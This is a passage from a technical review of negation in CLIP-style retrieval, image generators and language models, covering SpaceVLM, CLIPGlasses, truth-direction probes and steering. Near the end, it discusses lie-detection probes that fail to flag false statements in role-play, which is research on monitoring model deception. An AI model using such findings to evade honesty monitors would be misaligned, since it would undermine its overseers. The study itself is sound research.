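The paper's printed equation has a plus sign before the second term, but its algorithm correctly subtracts that term. With a cosine of 0.8 between A and N and a threshold of 0.9, θ is 36.9 degrees, α is 25.8 degrees, and d is about 1.16A − 0.22N. The cosine of d with A is 0.99, and its cosine with N is 0.72, down from 0.8 for A itself. Using the plus sign would have raised the cosine with N to 0.85.

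This is a much smaller correction than Widdows's. It also has a limitation, which the paper doesn't discuss, when the caps don't overlap. A's cap then needs no trimming and its centre is A, but the formula puts d slightly closer to N than A is. This happens at a threshold of 0.9 if the cosine between A and N is below 0.62, and at 0.95 if it is below about 0.81. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues found the best thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95. Captions that share a template are often close together in CLIP, so the caps probably overlap in many cases, but at thresholds near 0.95 the formula may subtract very little.

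They tested the method on NegBench with seven models. The table gives the percentage of COCO queries for which the top-ranked photo was correct. The first column uses ordinary captions, and the other two use captions with a negation.

| Model | Ordinary captions | Negated captions | Negated captions with SpaceVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 29.8 | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.1 |
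| ConCLIP | 28.8 | 25.7 | 28.8 |
| NegCLIP | 46.1 | 41.0 | 45.5 |
| NegCLIP, further tuned on negation | 44.3 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| AIMV2 | 41.0 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| SigLIP-2 | 43.4 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

With SpaceVLM, every model scores almost the same on negated captions as on ordinary ones. But NegBench makes its negated queries by adding a negation to an ordinary caption, and SpaceVLM's language model then removes it. Searching with A alone would probably give about the same scores as the first column. These results show that the negated words were lowering CLIP's scores, but they give little evidence that subtracting N helps.

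The multiple-choice task is a better test, because a caption that mentions only what is absent can't be judged without N. CLIP's accuracy on questions with a negated answer rose from 6.6% to 71.8% on COCO and from 3.0% to 84.2% on VOC2007. A medical version of CLIP improved from 45.5% to 67.4% at choosing between an affirmative and a negated description of a chest X-ray. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues didn't train CLIP itself, and they call the method training-free, but they did use small subsets of the COCO and VOC2007 data to fine-tune the language model that splits the captions.

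### The proof that one vector is not enough

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues motivate SpaceVLM with a proof that no single vector can represent "not a cat". Suppose a unit vector n could separate the two kinds of image. Then for some threshold β and margin δ > 0, every cat image would have a dot product with n of at most β, and every other image would have one of at least β + δ. Take m images without cats, with embeddings u₁ to uₘ, and suppose that no two have a cosine above a small number γ. Adding up their dot products with n gives

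m(β + δ) ≤ n·(u₁ + … + uₘ) ≤ √(m + γm(m − 1))

If γ shrinks to zero, then β + δ ≤ 1/√m. This bound approaches zero as the number of images grows, so β + δ can't be positive. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues conclude that this contradicts δ > 0.

The inequality doesn't rule out a single vector for "not", because β can be negative. Suppose c is the embedding of "a cat", cat images have a cosine of at least 0.3 with it, and all other images have at most 0.2. Let n = −c. Cat images then score −0.3 or less and the others −0.2 or more, so n separates them with β = −0.3 and δ = 0.1. The sum β + δ is −0.2, as the inequality requires. The negative scores don't matter, because a search only uses their order. In general, if a vector separates cats from everything else, its opposite ranks everything else above cats by the same margin.

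The assumption about γ is also doubtful. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that CLIP's embeddings of a single modality, such as images, cluster in part of the space. If unrelated photos had cosines of 0.5 with one another, the bound on β + δ would be about 0.71 instead of zero, and the threshold could even be positive.

The inequality does establish the weaker claim that if images without cats are nearly perpendicular to one another, no vector can have a high cosine with all of them. So "not a cat" can't be close to every image it describes the way "a cat" can. This matters when a model compares captions for one image, because a true negated caption may score lower than a false affirmative one. It matters less when a model ranks images for one query.

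SpaceVLM is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Its final score is the cosine between an image and a single vector, d. In a demonstration on small photos from the CIFAR-100 collection, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues set A to "This is a photo" and N to "A photo of a mountain". The top five results were varied and none had the label "mountain", which the proof was supposed to rule out for a single vector.

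CLIP's rankings for "a X" and "no X" are nearly identical, which shows that its text encoder doesn't produce such a vector. This limitation comes from what the encoder learned, and more or different training could in principle change it.

### The trade-off in mixed queries

A query such as "a dog but not a cat" is also difficult because one score has to reward the dog and penalise the cat. Suppose the query vector is A − λN, where A represents the dog, N represents the cat, and λ is the weight on the exclusion. The table uses invented similarities to show how three photos might score.

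| Photo | Similarity to "a dog" | Similarity to "a cat" | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.175 | −0.11 |
| Dog and cat | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.145 | −0.26 |
| Empty lawn | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

With no subtraction, the photo with both animals comes first. With λ = 0.5, the photo of the dog alone comes first. With λ = 2, the empty lawn comes first because it looks even less like a cat than a dog does. In this example, any weight between about 0.13 and 1.28 ranks the dog alone first, including SpaceVLM's (0.22 / 1.16, or 0.18) and Widdows's (0.8). Real collections contain many more photos, and the range that works for one collection may not work for another. The trade-off arises because CLIP's similarities are graded, and a dog looks somewhat like a cat. If each similarity were a yes or no, any positive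 weight would rank the dog alone first.

### Kang and colleagues' impossibility argument

Kang and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that no space like CLIP's could represent both basic image content and negation, however good its encoders. They require three things of negated captions:

1. "Not x" must be less similar to the caption "x" than to any other caption.
2. An image of x must be less similar to "not x" than to any other caption.
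3. "Not x" and "not y" must be more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are.

The third condition is needed because "not a dog" and "not a cat" are both true of almost everything, while "a dog" and "a cat" describe different things. Kang and colleagues argue that meeting the other conditions forces the vector for "not x" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "x". The third condition then fails, because reversing both vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged.

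Even if this argument is right, CLIP may still be able to search for images without x. If the vectors for "x" and "not x" are exact opposites, a search for "not x" ranks images of x last, as it should. The contradiction comes entirely from the third condition, which compares two captions with each other, and image search only compares captions with images.

The conditions can also hold when a caption and its negation aren't exact opposites. Let "dog" be (1, 0, 0) and "cat" be (0, 1, 0), for both captions and images, and let "not a dog" be (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and "not a cat" be (0, −0.8, 0.6). A dog image has a similarity of −0.8 to "not a dog" and 0 to both "cat" and "not a cat", so the first two conditions hold. The two negated captions have a similarity of 0.36, and "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0, so the third condition holds as well.

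The third entry in this example is a general negation direction. It makes negated captions resemble one another, but it can't affect the ranking because every image has a zero there. The exclusion comes entirely from the entry of −0.8, which differs between objects. This fits what Alshehri and colleagues measured in CLIP's own negated captions.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are lenient. Strictly, "not x" is a correct caption for any image without x, so it should have a cosine near 1 with every such image. One vector can't do that, because of the SpaceVLM inequality.

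Their remedy replaces the single vector with CLIP's embeddings for every word and every image patch. It computes the cosine between each word and each patch, and trains a small network to score the resulting grid. On NegBench's multiple-choice questions, a version trained on COCO photos raised accuracy from 41.5% to 48.6% for COCO and from 37.9% to 49.0% for VOC2007. A version trained on synthetic images scored below plain CLIP on both. Using the same size of CLIP, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues report 68.1% and 78.5% for SpaceVLM, which uses one vector per caption. SpaceVLM therefore did considerably better than the network, though the network was trained on simple template captions, which may have lowered its scores.

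### Learning what to subtract

SpaceVLM relies on a language model to find the excluded object. CLIPGlasses, the method that *Not Just What's There* introduces, tries to recover it from CLIP's own text encoder. One module, the Lens, combines the encoder's first three layers with its final output to predict n, the embedding of the excluded object. During training, its target is CLIP's embedding of a sentence such as "This image shows a dog". A second module, the Frame, looks at the caption and the image and predicts a weight λ between 0 and 1. Leaving out a constant factor, the score of an image i for a caption t is

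t·i − λ max(n·i, 0)

A small classifier turns the subtraction off when the caption contains no negation.

After training on 188,000 images, CLIPGlasses chose the right caption for 96.6% of new examples from the same dataset, and ConCLIP did so for 99.7%. On NegBench's COCO questions, which neither had trained on, CLIPGlasses scored 34.5% and ConCLIP 25.7%. When trained on only 5,000 images, CLIPGlasses scored 93.4% on the first test, while ConCLIP fell to 65.9%. CLIPGlasses also did less damage to CLIP's object recognition, lowering its ImageNet accuracy from 53.9% to 53.3%, while ConCLIP lowered it to 51.0%. CLIPGlasses scored far below SpaceVLM on NegBench, but the two papers must have measured accuracy differently, since one reports 10.2% for NegCLIP and the other 26.8%.

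Because λ depends on the image, the full method can't be reduced to one query vector. Its ablations suggest that this dependence isn't very important. When the Frame was given only the text, accuracy on the first test fell from 96.6% to 93.8%. In that version, every image with a positive similarity to n gets the score (t − λn)·i, which is proportional to its cosine with the single vector t − λn. Removing the learned weight lowered accuracy to 63.7%. The weight also varied sensibly with the wording. It was highest for "no", lower for "not any" and "appears to be absent", and lowest for "may not be".

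### A more elaborate version without training

Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, in *Negation Matters*, combine the two approaches without training anything. For "A picture with a girl but no dog", a language model with 14 billion parameters extracts the affirmative part, the excluded object, and a description of the scene with both. It also rates the negation as strong, moderate or weak. The method, SpaceVLM-DRC, then builds three directions with the SpaceVLM formula:

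- the affirmative part, away from the excluded object
- the affirmative part, away from the scene with both
- the full original caption, away from the excluded object

An image's score is a weighted average of its cosines with these directions, minus a penalty for similarity to the excluded object. The penalty's weight is 0.45 for a strong negation and 0.15 for a weak one.

On NegBench's COCO queries, the new method ranked the right photo first 30.2% of the time, compared with 29.9% for SpaceVLM and 25.0% for CLIP. SpaceVLM was slightly better at placing the right photo in the top five or ten. On MSR-VTT, a video collection, the new method had a larger lead over SpaceVLM, 28.9% to 26.1%. CLIP scores 26.4% there with ordinary captions, so the new method does more than delete the negated words.

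Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar report two COCO results for the method without its penalty, 29.1% in one table and 27.7% in another, so the penalty added either 1.1 or 2.5 points. They also reprint the SpaceVLM formula with the plus sign. For captions whose caps overlap, the ones that most need separating, that formula moves the query towards the excluded object. If their code does the same, that might explain why the first direction alone scored only 27.2%, while SpaceVLM scored 29.9% with the same direction. Their different language model and thresholds could also explain the gap.

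Whenever an image has a positive similarity to the excluded object, SpaceVLM-DRC's three directions and penalty add up to a single vector per query, and the image's score is its dot product with that vector.

### Negative guidance in image generators

Image generators have the same problem with "not", and the error is easy to see because the unwanted object appears in the picture. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested their direction in GALIP, which generates pictures from CLIP text embeddings. They used 107 prompts with a negation, and a multimodal language model checked the pictures. The table gives the results as percentages.

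| Text encoder | Wanted content present | Excluded content absent | Both | Both, with SpaceVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.3 | 28.5 | 27.3 | 59.7 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 98.1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 61.8 |
| NegationCLIP | 98.8 | 45.2 | 44.5 | 58.6 |
| ConCLIP | 27.7 | 68.3 | 11.0 | 48.2 |

Subtraction more than doubled plain CLIP's success rate, raising it well above the best fine-tuned encoder's. With subtraction, fine-tuning made little difference, except that ConCLIP remained worse. The excluded object still appeared in about 40% of the pictures, so moving the embedding away from it often wasn't enough.

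Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, usually handle exclusions with a negative prompt. The user types "a rainy street" in one field and "umbrella" in another. At each step the model makes one prediction for each prompt, p_A and p_N, and combines them:

p = p_N + s(p_A − p_N) = s·p_A − (s − 1)p_N

With a guidance strength of s = 5, the result is 5p_A − 4p_N. The coefficients add up to 1, so anything the predictions share, such as a grey sky, keeps its normal strength, while the differences grow. SpaceVLM's coefficients in the earlier example add up to 0.95, so it also keeps most of what A and N share. Widdows's coefficients, 1 and −0.8, add up to 0.2, which is why that operator loses so much of the original query.

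In negative guidance, the model recomputes both predictions from the unfinished picture at every step, so the guidance isn't a fixed vector and can change as the picture takes shape. This requires running the model twice per step. SpaceVLM's direction doesn't transfer directly to Stable Diffusion and similar models, which take a separate embedding for each token of the prompt instead of one for the whole text.

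### What each method has to know about the query

All these methods subtract something specific to the excluded object, so each needs a way to identify it. A general negation direction doesn't.

| Method | What it needs from the query | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Widdows's operator | The wanted and unwanted terms | The user, who writes NOT between them |
| SpaceVLM | Two affirmative captions, A and N | A language model |
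| SpaceVLM-DRC | A, N, the scene with both, and the strength of the negation | A language model, prompted twice |
| CLIPGlasses | Whether there is a negation, the embedding of N, and a weight | Modules trained on 5,000 to 188,000 images with captions |
| Negative prompt | A and N | The user, who types them separately |
| General negation direction | Whether there is a negation | A list of cues or a classifier |

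Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues found that a language model with about a billion parameters did the splitting with a good balance of speed and accuracy. But any mistake in the split carries over into the query vector, and some exclusions are hard to subtract even when the split is right. *Not Just What's There* gives "not authentic" as an example that current methods can't handle, because a photo doesn't plainly show authenticity.

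In return, these methods distinguish "a dog without a cat" from "a cat without a dog" by construction. In the earlier example, SpaceVLM would use 1.16 dog − 0.22 cat for the first query and 1.16 cat − 0.22 dog for the second, while the direction that Sammani and colleagues found is the same for both.

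## Negation and truth directions in language models

Several of the methods for CLIP rely on a language model to separate what a user wants from what the user excludes. But language models also have trouble with "not". Some researchers have traced how a model gets from "not an amphibian" to "dog". Others have asked whether a direction that separates true statements from false ones still does so when the statements contain a negation.

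### Models respond to "not" but often answer wrongly

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six language models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right next word, here "dog", higher than the wrong one, "frog". They paired each negated prompt with an affirmative one that had "indeed" in place of "not", making 648 pairs from 162 questions and four templates. All six were base models with no chat training and roughly 7 billion parameters, so the accuracies may not apply to current assistants.

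| Model | Affirmative prompts correct (%) | Negated prompts correct (%) | "Not" shifts the scores the right way (%) | Negated prompts correct with late attention off (%) | Attention off from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |
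| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |

The models got only about half of the negated prompts right. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, the negated prompt favoured the right answer more than the affirmative prompt did. Adding "not" nearly always shifts the models' predictions in the right direction, but often by too little to change which word they rank first.

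Zhou and colleagues think the models' accuracy is near 50% because they are biased towards the affirmative answer, not because they are guessing. During OLMo-2's training, accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply and then partly recovered. This pattern makes sense if the model first learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" and only later learned to use "not", but it would be odd if the model were only guessing.

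They traced the bias to attention in the later layers. To switch attention off, they let each token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no useful information. This is a fairly mild change, because the last token already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to those two tokens. Switching off attention from about the middle of the network onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points and kept accuracy on affirmative prompts close to normal.

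Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the gains, so the gains are probably a little too large. Even with the late attention off, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so these shortcuts can't be the only problem. Skipping the later layers helped less, raising Llama's accuracy only to 53.6%. The later MLPs therefore seem to improve accuracy, even though the attention around them reduces it.

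### How a model gets from "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a model could process the phrase "not gas". In suppression, the model promotes words for every state of matter and then lowers the scores of words related to gas. In construction, it builds a representation of the whole phrase that directly promotes words such as "solid". Simply adding the representations of "not" and "gas" wouldn't be enough, because "not" could apply to any concept and doesn't indicate the answer by itself.

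In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the last token of the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect from that token's activation whether the prompt was negated, with almost perfect accuracy. In Llama, attention around layer 14 then carries information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Switching off this attention sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Switching off attention around layer 17 increased accuracy, so the shortcuts are probably in those later layers.

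Zhou and colleagues used the model's final matrix to convert the middle layers' attention outputs into scores for words. For "not gas", the outputs promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". Another language model then checked the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers. For more than 80% of prompts, it found at least one that fitted the negated phrase, and for more than 30%, it found a word related to the original concept among the most demoted words. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both construct the negated meaning and suppress the original concept, but that construction is more important.

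There is good evidence that both happen, but the comparison between them is weaker. One suitable word at any of the nine layers was enough to count, and the researchers don't report how often such words appeared for affirmative prompts. More words may also fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The researchers also looked for support in sparse autoencoder features of the later MLPs. For a prompt about operating systems that aren't open source, one feature promoted "Windows", but they found such interpretable features for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected.

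The result at layer 4 comes from reading activations, while the results at layers 14 and 17 come from interventions. Zhou and colleagues didn't test steering, which would have meant adding the "not" direction to affirmative prompts. Later layers would then have had to combine a general "not" signal with "gas" to produce "solid". The general negation direction in CLIP needs a similar step to exclude the right object.

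### Which attention heads matter in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for individual attention heads that process negation in GPT-2 Small, a much older model with twelve layers. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and computed a score for each:

score = log P(t | affirmative text) − log P(t | negated text)

Here t is a target word that could come next. In sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", copying the output of one head at a time from the affirmative run into the negated one changed the score most for heads in layers 4 to 6, especially head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. Switching off the top heads raised the average score for all five kinds of negation tested, including "never" and "can't", while switching off random heads made little difference.

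It is harder to tell whether these heads help. Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure to handle negation, and by this measure GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capital cities. But some of these positive scores may come from correct responses, unless the targets were words that should become more likely after a negation. For example, if t is "Paris" and the text is about the capital of France, a model that handles "not" correctly should make t less likely after the negated text, which gives a positive score.

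The effect also barely transferred to xNot360, a separate set of 360 more natural sentence pairs. Switching off the same heads lowered the average score there from 0.762 to 0.755, a tiny change in the opposite direction. Heads that matter for template sentences may therefore contribute little to how the model handles negation elsewhere.

### Steering a model to find the negated words

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used steering to make models analyse negated sentences rather than to negate anything. They computed a function vector from prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task. The vector is the sum of the average outputs, over these prompts, of the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model do the task without any examples.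 They also tested task vectors, which replace the last token's activation with one from a prompt that contains examples.

GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B had two tasks, both using sentences from reviews. One was to copy the negation cue from a sentence, and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that the cue negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

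At the best layers, the vectors produced the right negation cue about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. They produced the right scope between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, the type of vector and the answer format. These percentages cover only sentences the model had already got right with ten examples in the prompt. With those examples, GPT-J found the cue in 62.0% of all test sentences and Qwen in 64.3%.

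Finding the negation cue may not require much understanding. The only cues in the data were "not", "no" and "n't", and a simple baseline found the right one 64.7% of the time, slightly more often than either model did with examples. A vector that just makes the model output "not" could do quite well. Finding the scope is a better test of whether a model can identify what a sentence negates, and steering was much less successful at it. Having to produce an answer of several words with one vector could explain part of the difficulty, but not all of it, because the vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope.

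### Truth and negation in a two-by-two design

A truth direction is a direction along which a model's activations for true statements differ from those for false ones. Negation is a good test of whether such a direction transfers, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but changes few of its words. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may work well on new affirmative statements and fail on negated ones.

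To study this, researchers use four kinds of statement:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France. | Paris is in Japan. |
| Negated | Paris is not in Japan. | Paris is not in France. |

Each row gives a mean difference:

t_A = average of true affirmative − average of false affirmative

t_N = average of true negated − average of false negated

If truth had exactly the same effect on activations in both rows, t_A and t_N would be equal. When they differ, their sum and difference are more useful:

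t_G = t_A + t_N

t_P = t_A − t_N

The general direction, t_G, represents what truth has in common across affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction, t_P, represents the part that reverses when a statement contains a negation. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are on the same side along t_P, although one is true and the other false. So t_P tracks whether a statement would be true without its "not", or perhaps just whether "Paris" and "France" go together. A direction that detects the word "not" would instead separate the two statements.

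In a two-dimensional example, let t_A = (1, 1). Subtracting each row's average from its activations removes the effect of the word "not" itself. A probe along t_A then gives true affirmative statements a reading t_A·t_A = 2 higher than false ones. For negated statements, the gap is t_A·t_N. The table shows the results for two possible values of t_N.

| | t_N = (1, −1) | t_N = (0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
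| t_G | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| t_P | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Gap along t_A, negated statements | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gap along t_G, affirmative statements | 2 | 1.5 |
| Gap along t_G, negated statements | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gap along t_P, affirmative statements | 2 | 2.5 |
| Gap along t_P, negated statements | −2 | −1.75 |

A probe along t_A is at chance on negated statements when t_N is (1, −1). When t_N is (0.5, −1), it tends to give false negated statements higher readings than true ones. In both cases, a probe along t_G works for affirmative and negated statements, while a probe along t_P gets the negated ones backwards.

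Since t_A is half of t_G + t_P and t_N is half of t_G − t_P,

t_A·t_N = (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / 4

A probe trained on affirmative statements therefore transfers to negated ones if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gives reversed predictions if t_G is shorter. The sum of t_A and t_N can fail if they point in nearly opposite directions and one is much longer than the other. Scaling both to length 1 before adding them avoids this unless they point in exactly opposite directions, in which case no single direction can work for both affirmative and negated statements.

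### Probes that failed on negated statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, or probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with LLaMA 30b and then tested the probes on negated statements. The table gives the range of accuracies across three of the model's last nine layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

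| Topic | Affirmative statements (%) | Negated, after training on affirmative statements only (%) | Negated, after adding negated statements from the other topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than guessing on negated ones. Adding negated examples from the other topic helped only a little, even though the training data then included the affirmative versions of the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that coincides with truth only in the training data. One possibility they suggest is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and be right half the time, so accuracies below 40% suggest that the probes were partly tracking whether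 the statement would be true without "not", as t_P does.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't both near 0.5. In two of the three layers, the probe learned to detect negation. It gave affirmative statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, whether or not they were true. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%.

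### A two-dimensional account

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with the general and polarity directions. They collected statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated each one by inserting "not". For an affirmative or negated statement on topic i, they modelled the activation at the final full stop as

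a = μᵢ + τg + τpq

Here μᵢ is the average activation for that topic, calculated separately for affirmative and negated statements. The truth label τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vectors g and q, fitted by least squares, point along t_G and t_P when the data are balanced.

The researchers tested the directions at layer 12 of the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, on topics they had not used to fit them. They centred the activations for affirmative and negated statements separately, which requires knowing which statements contain a negation. The general direction was highly accurate for both kinds of statement. The polarity direction was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong for negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

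Their practical method, TTPD, avoids this by combining the general direction with a second direction that indicates whether a statement is affirmative. The table compares TTPD's accuracy with that of logistic regression and contrast-consistent search.

| Test | TTPD (%) | Logistic regression (%) | Contrast-consistent search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
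| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Clear lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95 | 79 | 73 |

Ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics when its training data included both affirmative and negated statements. So the simplest way to fix the failure on negation is to train on negated statements from many topics. TTPD had an advantage on less familiar inputs, although the role-play test included only 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

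Two directions didn't capture all of the variation related to truth. The first two principal components accounted for a little over 60% of it. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a probe trained on statements about cities could still separate true from false statements on that topic. A probe trained on one topic can pick up these topic-specific signals, which is a reason to train on many topics.

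### Transfer depends on the model and the layer

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem lay in the probes or in the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is completely reversed.

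| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

In all but the weakest models, the four kinds of probe gave similar results. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong about the cause, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. As a control, they trained the probes on a Llama-3.1-8B model with random weights. For statements about animals, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction.

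The trend is fairly convincing, but an AUROC just above 0.5 was enough to count as a success. The number of parameters can't be the only factor, since LLaMA 30b is larger than both the 8- and 13-billion-parameter models. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer of each model. In Llama-2-7B, truth was hard to read at that layer for five of the six topics, so another layer might have given a different result.

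Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked at every layer. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. Probes in the middle layers transferred well to the negated statements.

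The lengths of t_G and t_P explain this change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G only about 10%, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should label negated ones the wrong way round. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, which is the chance case in the worked example. In later layers, t_G explained more than t_P. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional structure there is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. Bao and colleagues probed the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and the chat version at layer 13. Both layers are near the point where t_G and t_P are equally strong, which may be why the probes transferred on only four topics in these models.

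Poulis and colleagues describe the probes on early layers as mainly capturing polarity. More precisely, the early layers seem to represent whether Paris and France go together, before the model has applied "not". This timing fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that, in the base version of the same model, attention around layer 14 passes on the meaning of the whole negated phrase. However, the choice of layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes failed near the end of the network.

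*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a clear case of reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, compared with −0.32 in the second case of the worked example. A probe along t_A had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954.

Vicidomini also showed that the choice of estimator can determine which direction a researcher finds. The first principal component of the differences between true and false statements, computed over both affirmative and negated pairs, had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Principal component analysis ignores the sign of each difference, so the polarity parts reinforce one another. In a mean difference over equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, the polarity parts cancel and leave t_G. Someone who used the principal component as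 a truth direction would reverse true and false for negated statements.

### Limits beyond negation

A direction that transfers across negation can fail in other ways. Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple, negated and two-part statements about cities, the truth direction found with the question was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. They also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The harder statements were also longer, so length could explain part of the drop.

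Lie detection probes handle role-play less well than the 2024 results suggested. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the characters' false statements, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. This is a stricter test because a probe can't do well just by detecting which character is speaking. The paper, which Bürger co-authored, concludes that lie detection probes are far from reliable.

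### What a truth direction might do as a steering vector

All of these results about truth directions come from reading activations. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether models use the directions to produce their output, and Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse output. Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued that information in a model's activations should count as a belief only if the model uses it. Some evidence that models use truth directions comes from 2023 experiments, cited by Bao and colleagues, in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed activations along mean-difference truth directions and found strong effects on the model.

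A direction that perfectly separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they are negated, may still be poor for steering. In the first case of the worked example, false negated statements such as "Paris is not in France" average (−0.5, 0.5), and true negated statements average (0.5, −0.5). Adding (1, 0), which points along t_G, moves the average of the false ones to (0.5, 0.5). A probe along t_G now classifies them as true, but the second entry, the reading along t_P, still indicates that Paris is in France. The activation therefore represents both "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in France" as true, which no consistent statement would produce.

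A researcher would have to add t_N, which is (1, −1), to reach the average for true negated statements, and t_A, which is (1, 1), for affirmative ones. The correct vector therefore depends on whether the statement contains a negation. This may matter less in later layers, where t_P is weaker. Researchers could test this directly by steering affirmative and negated statements along t_G at layers 7, 12 and 20 and comparing the model's answers.

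## Steering what image and multimodal models see

All the pushes described so far acted on text, including the negation direction that Sammani and colleagues added in CLIP's text encoder. Researchers can also steer how a model processes images, for example to make a classifier ignore misleading writing in a photo or to stop a multimodal language model from describing objects that aren't there.

### Where to push

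CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that processes the patches of an image together with an extra summary token, whose final activation becomes the image's embedding. Adding a steering vector to the activations at an early or middle layer can change what the later layers extract from the image, and a researcher can add it to only some of the patches.

A push on the final embedding comes too late for that. If i is the embedding of an image, t the embedding of a caption and v a fixed vector, then

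t·(i + v) = t·i + t·v

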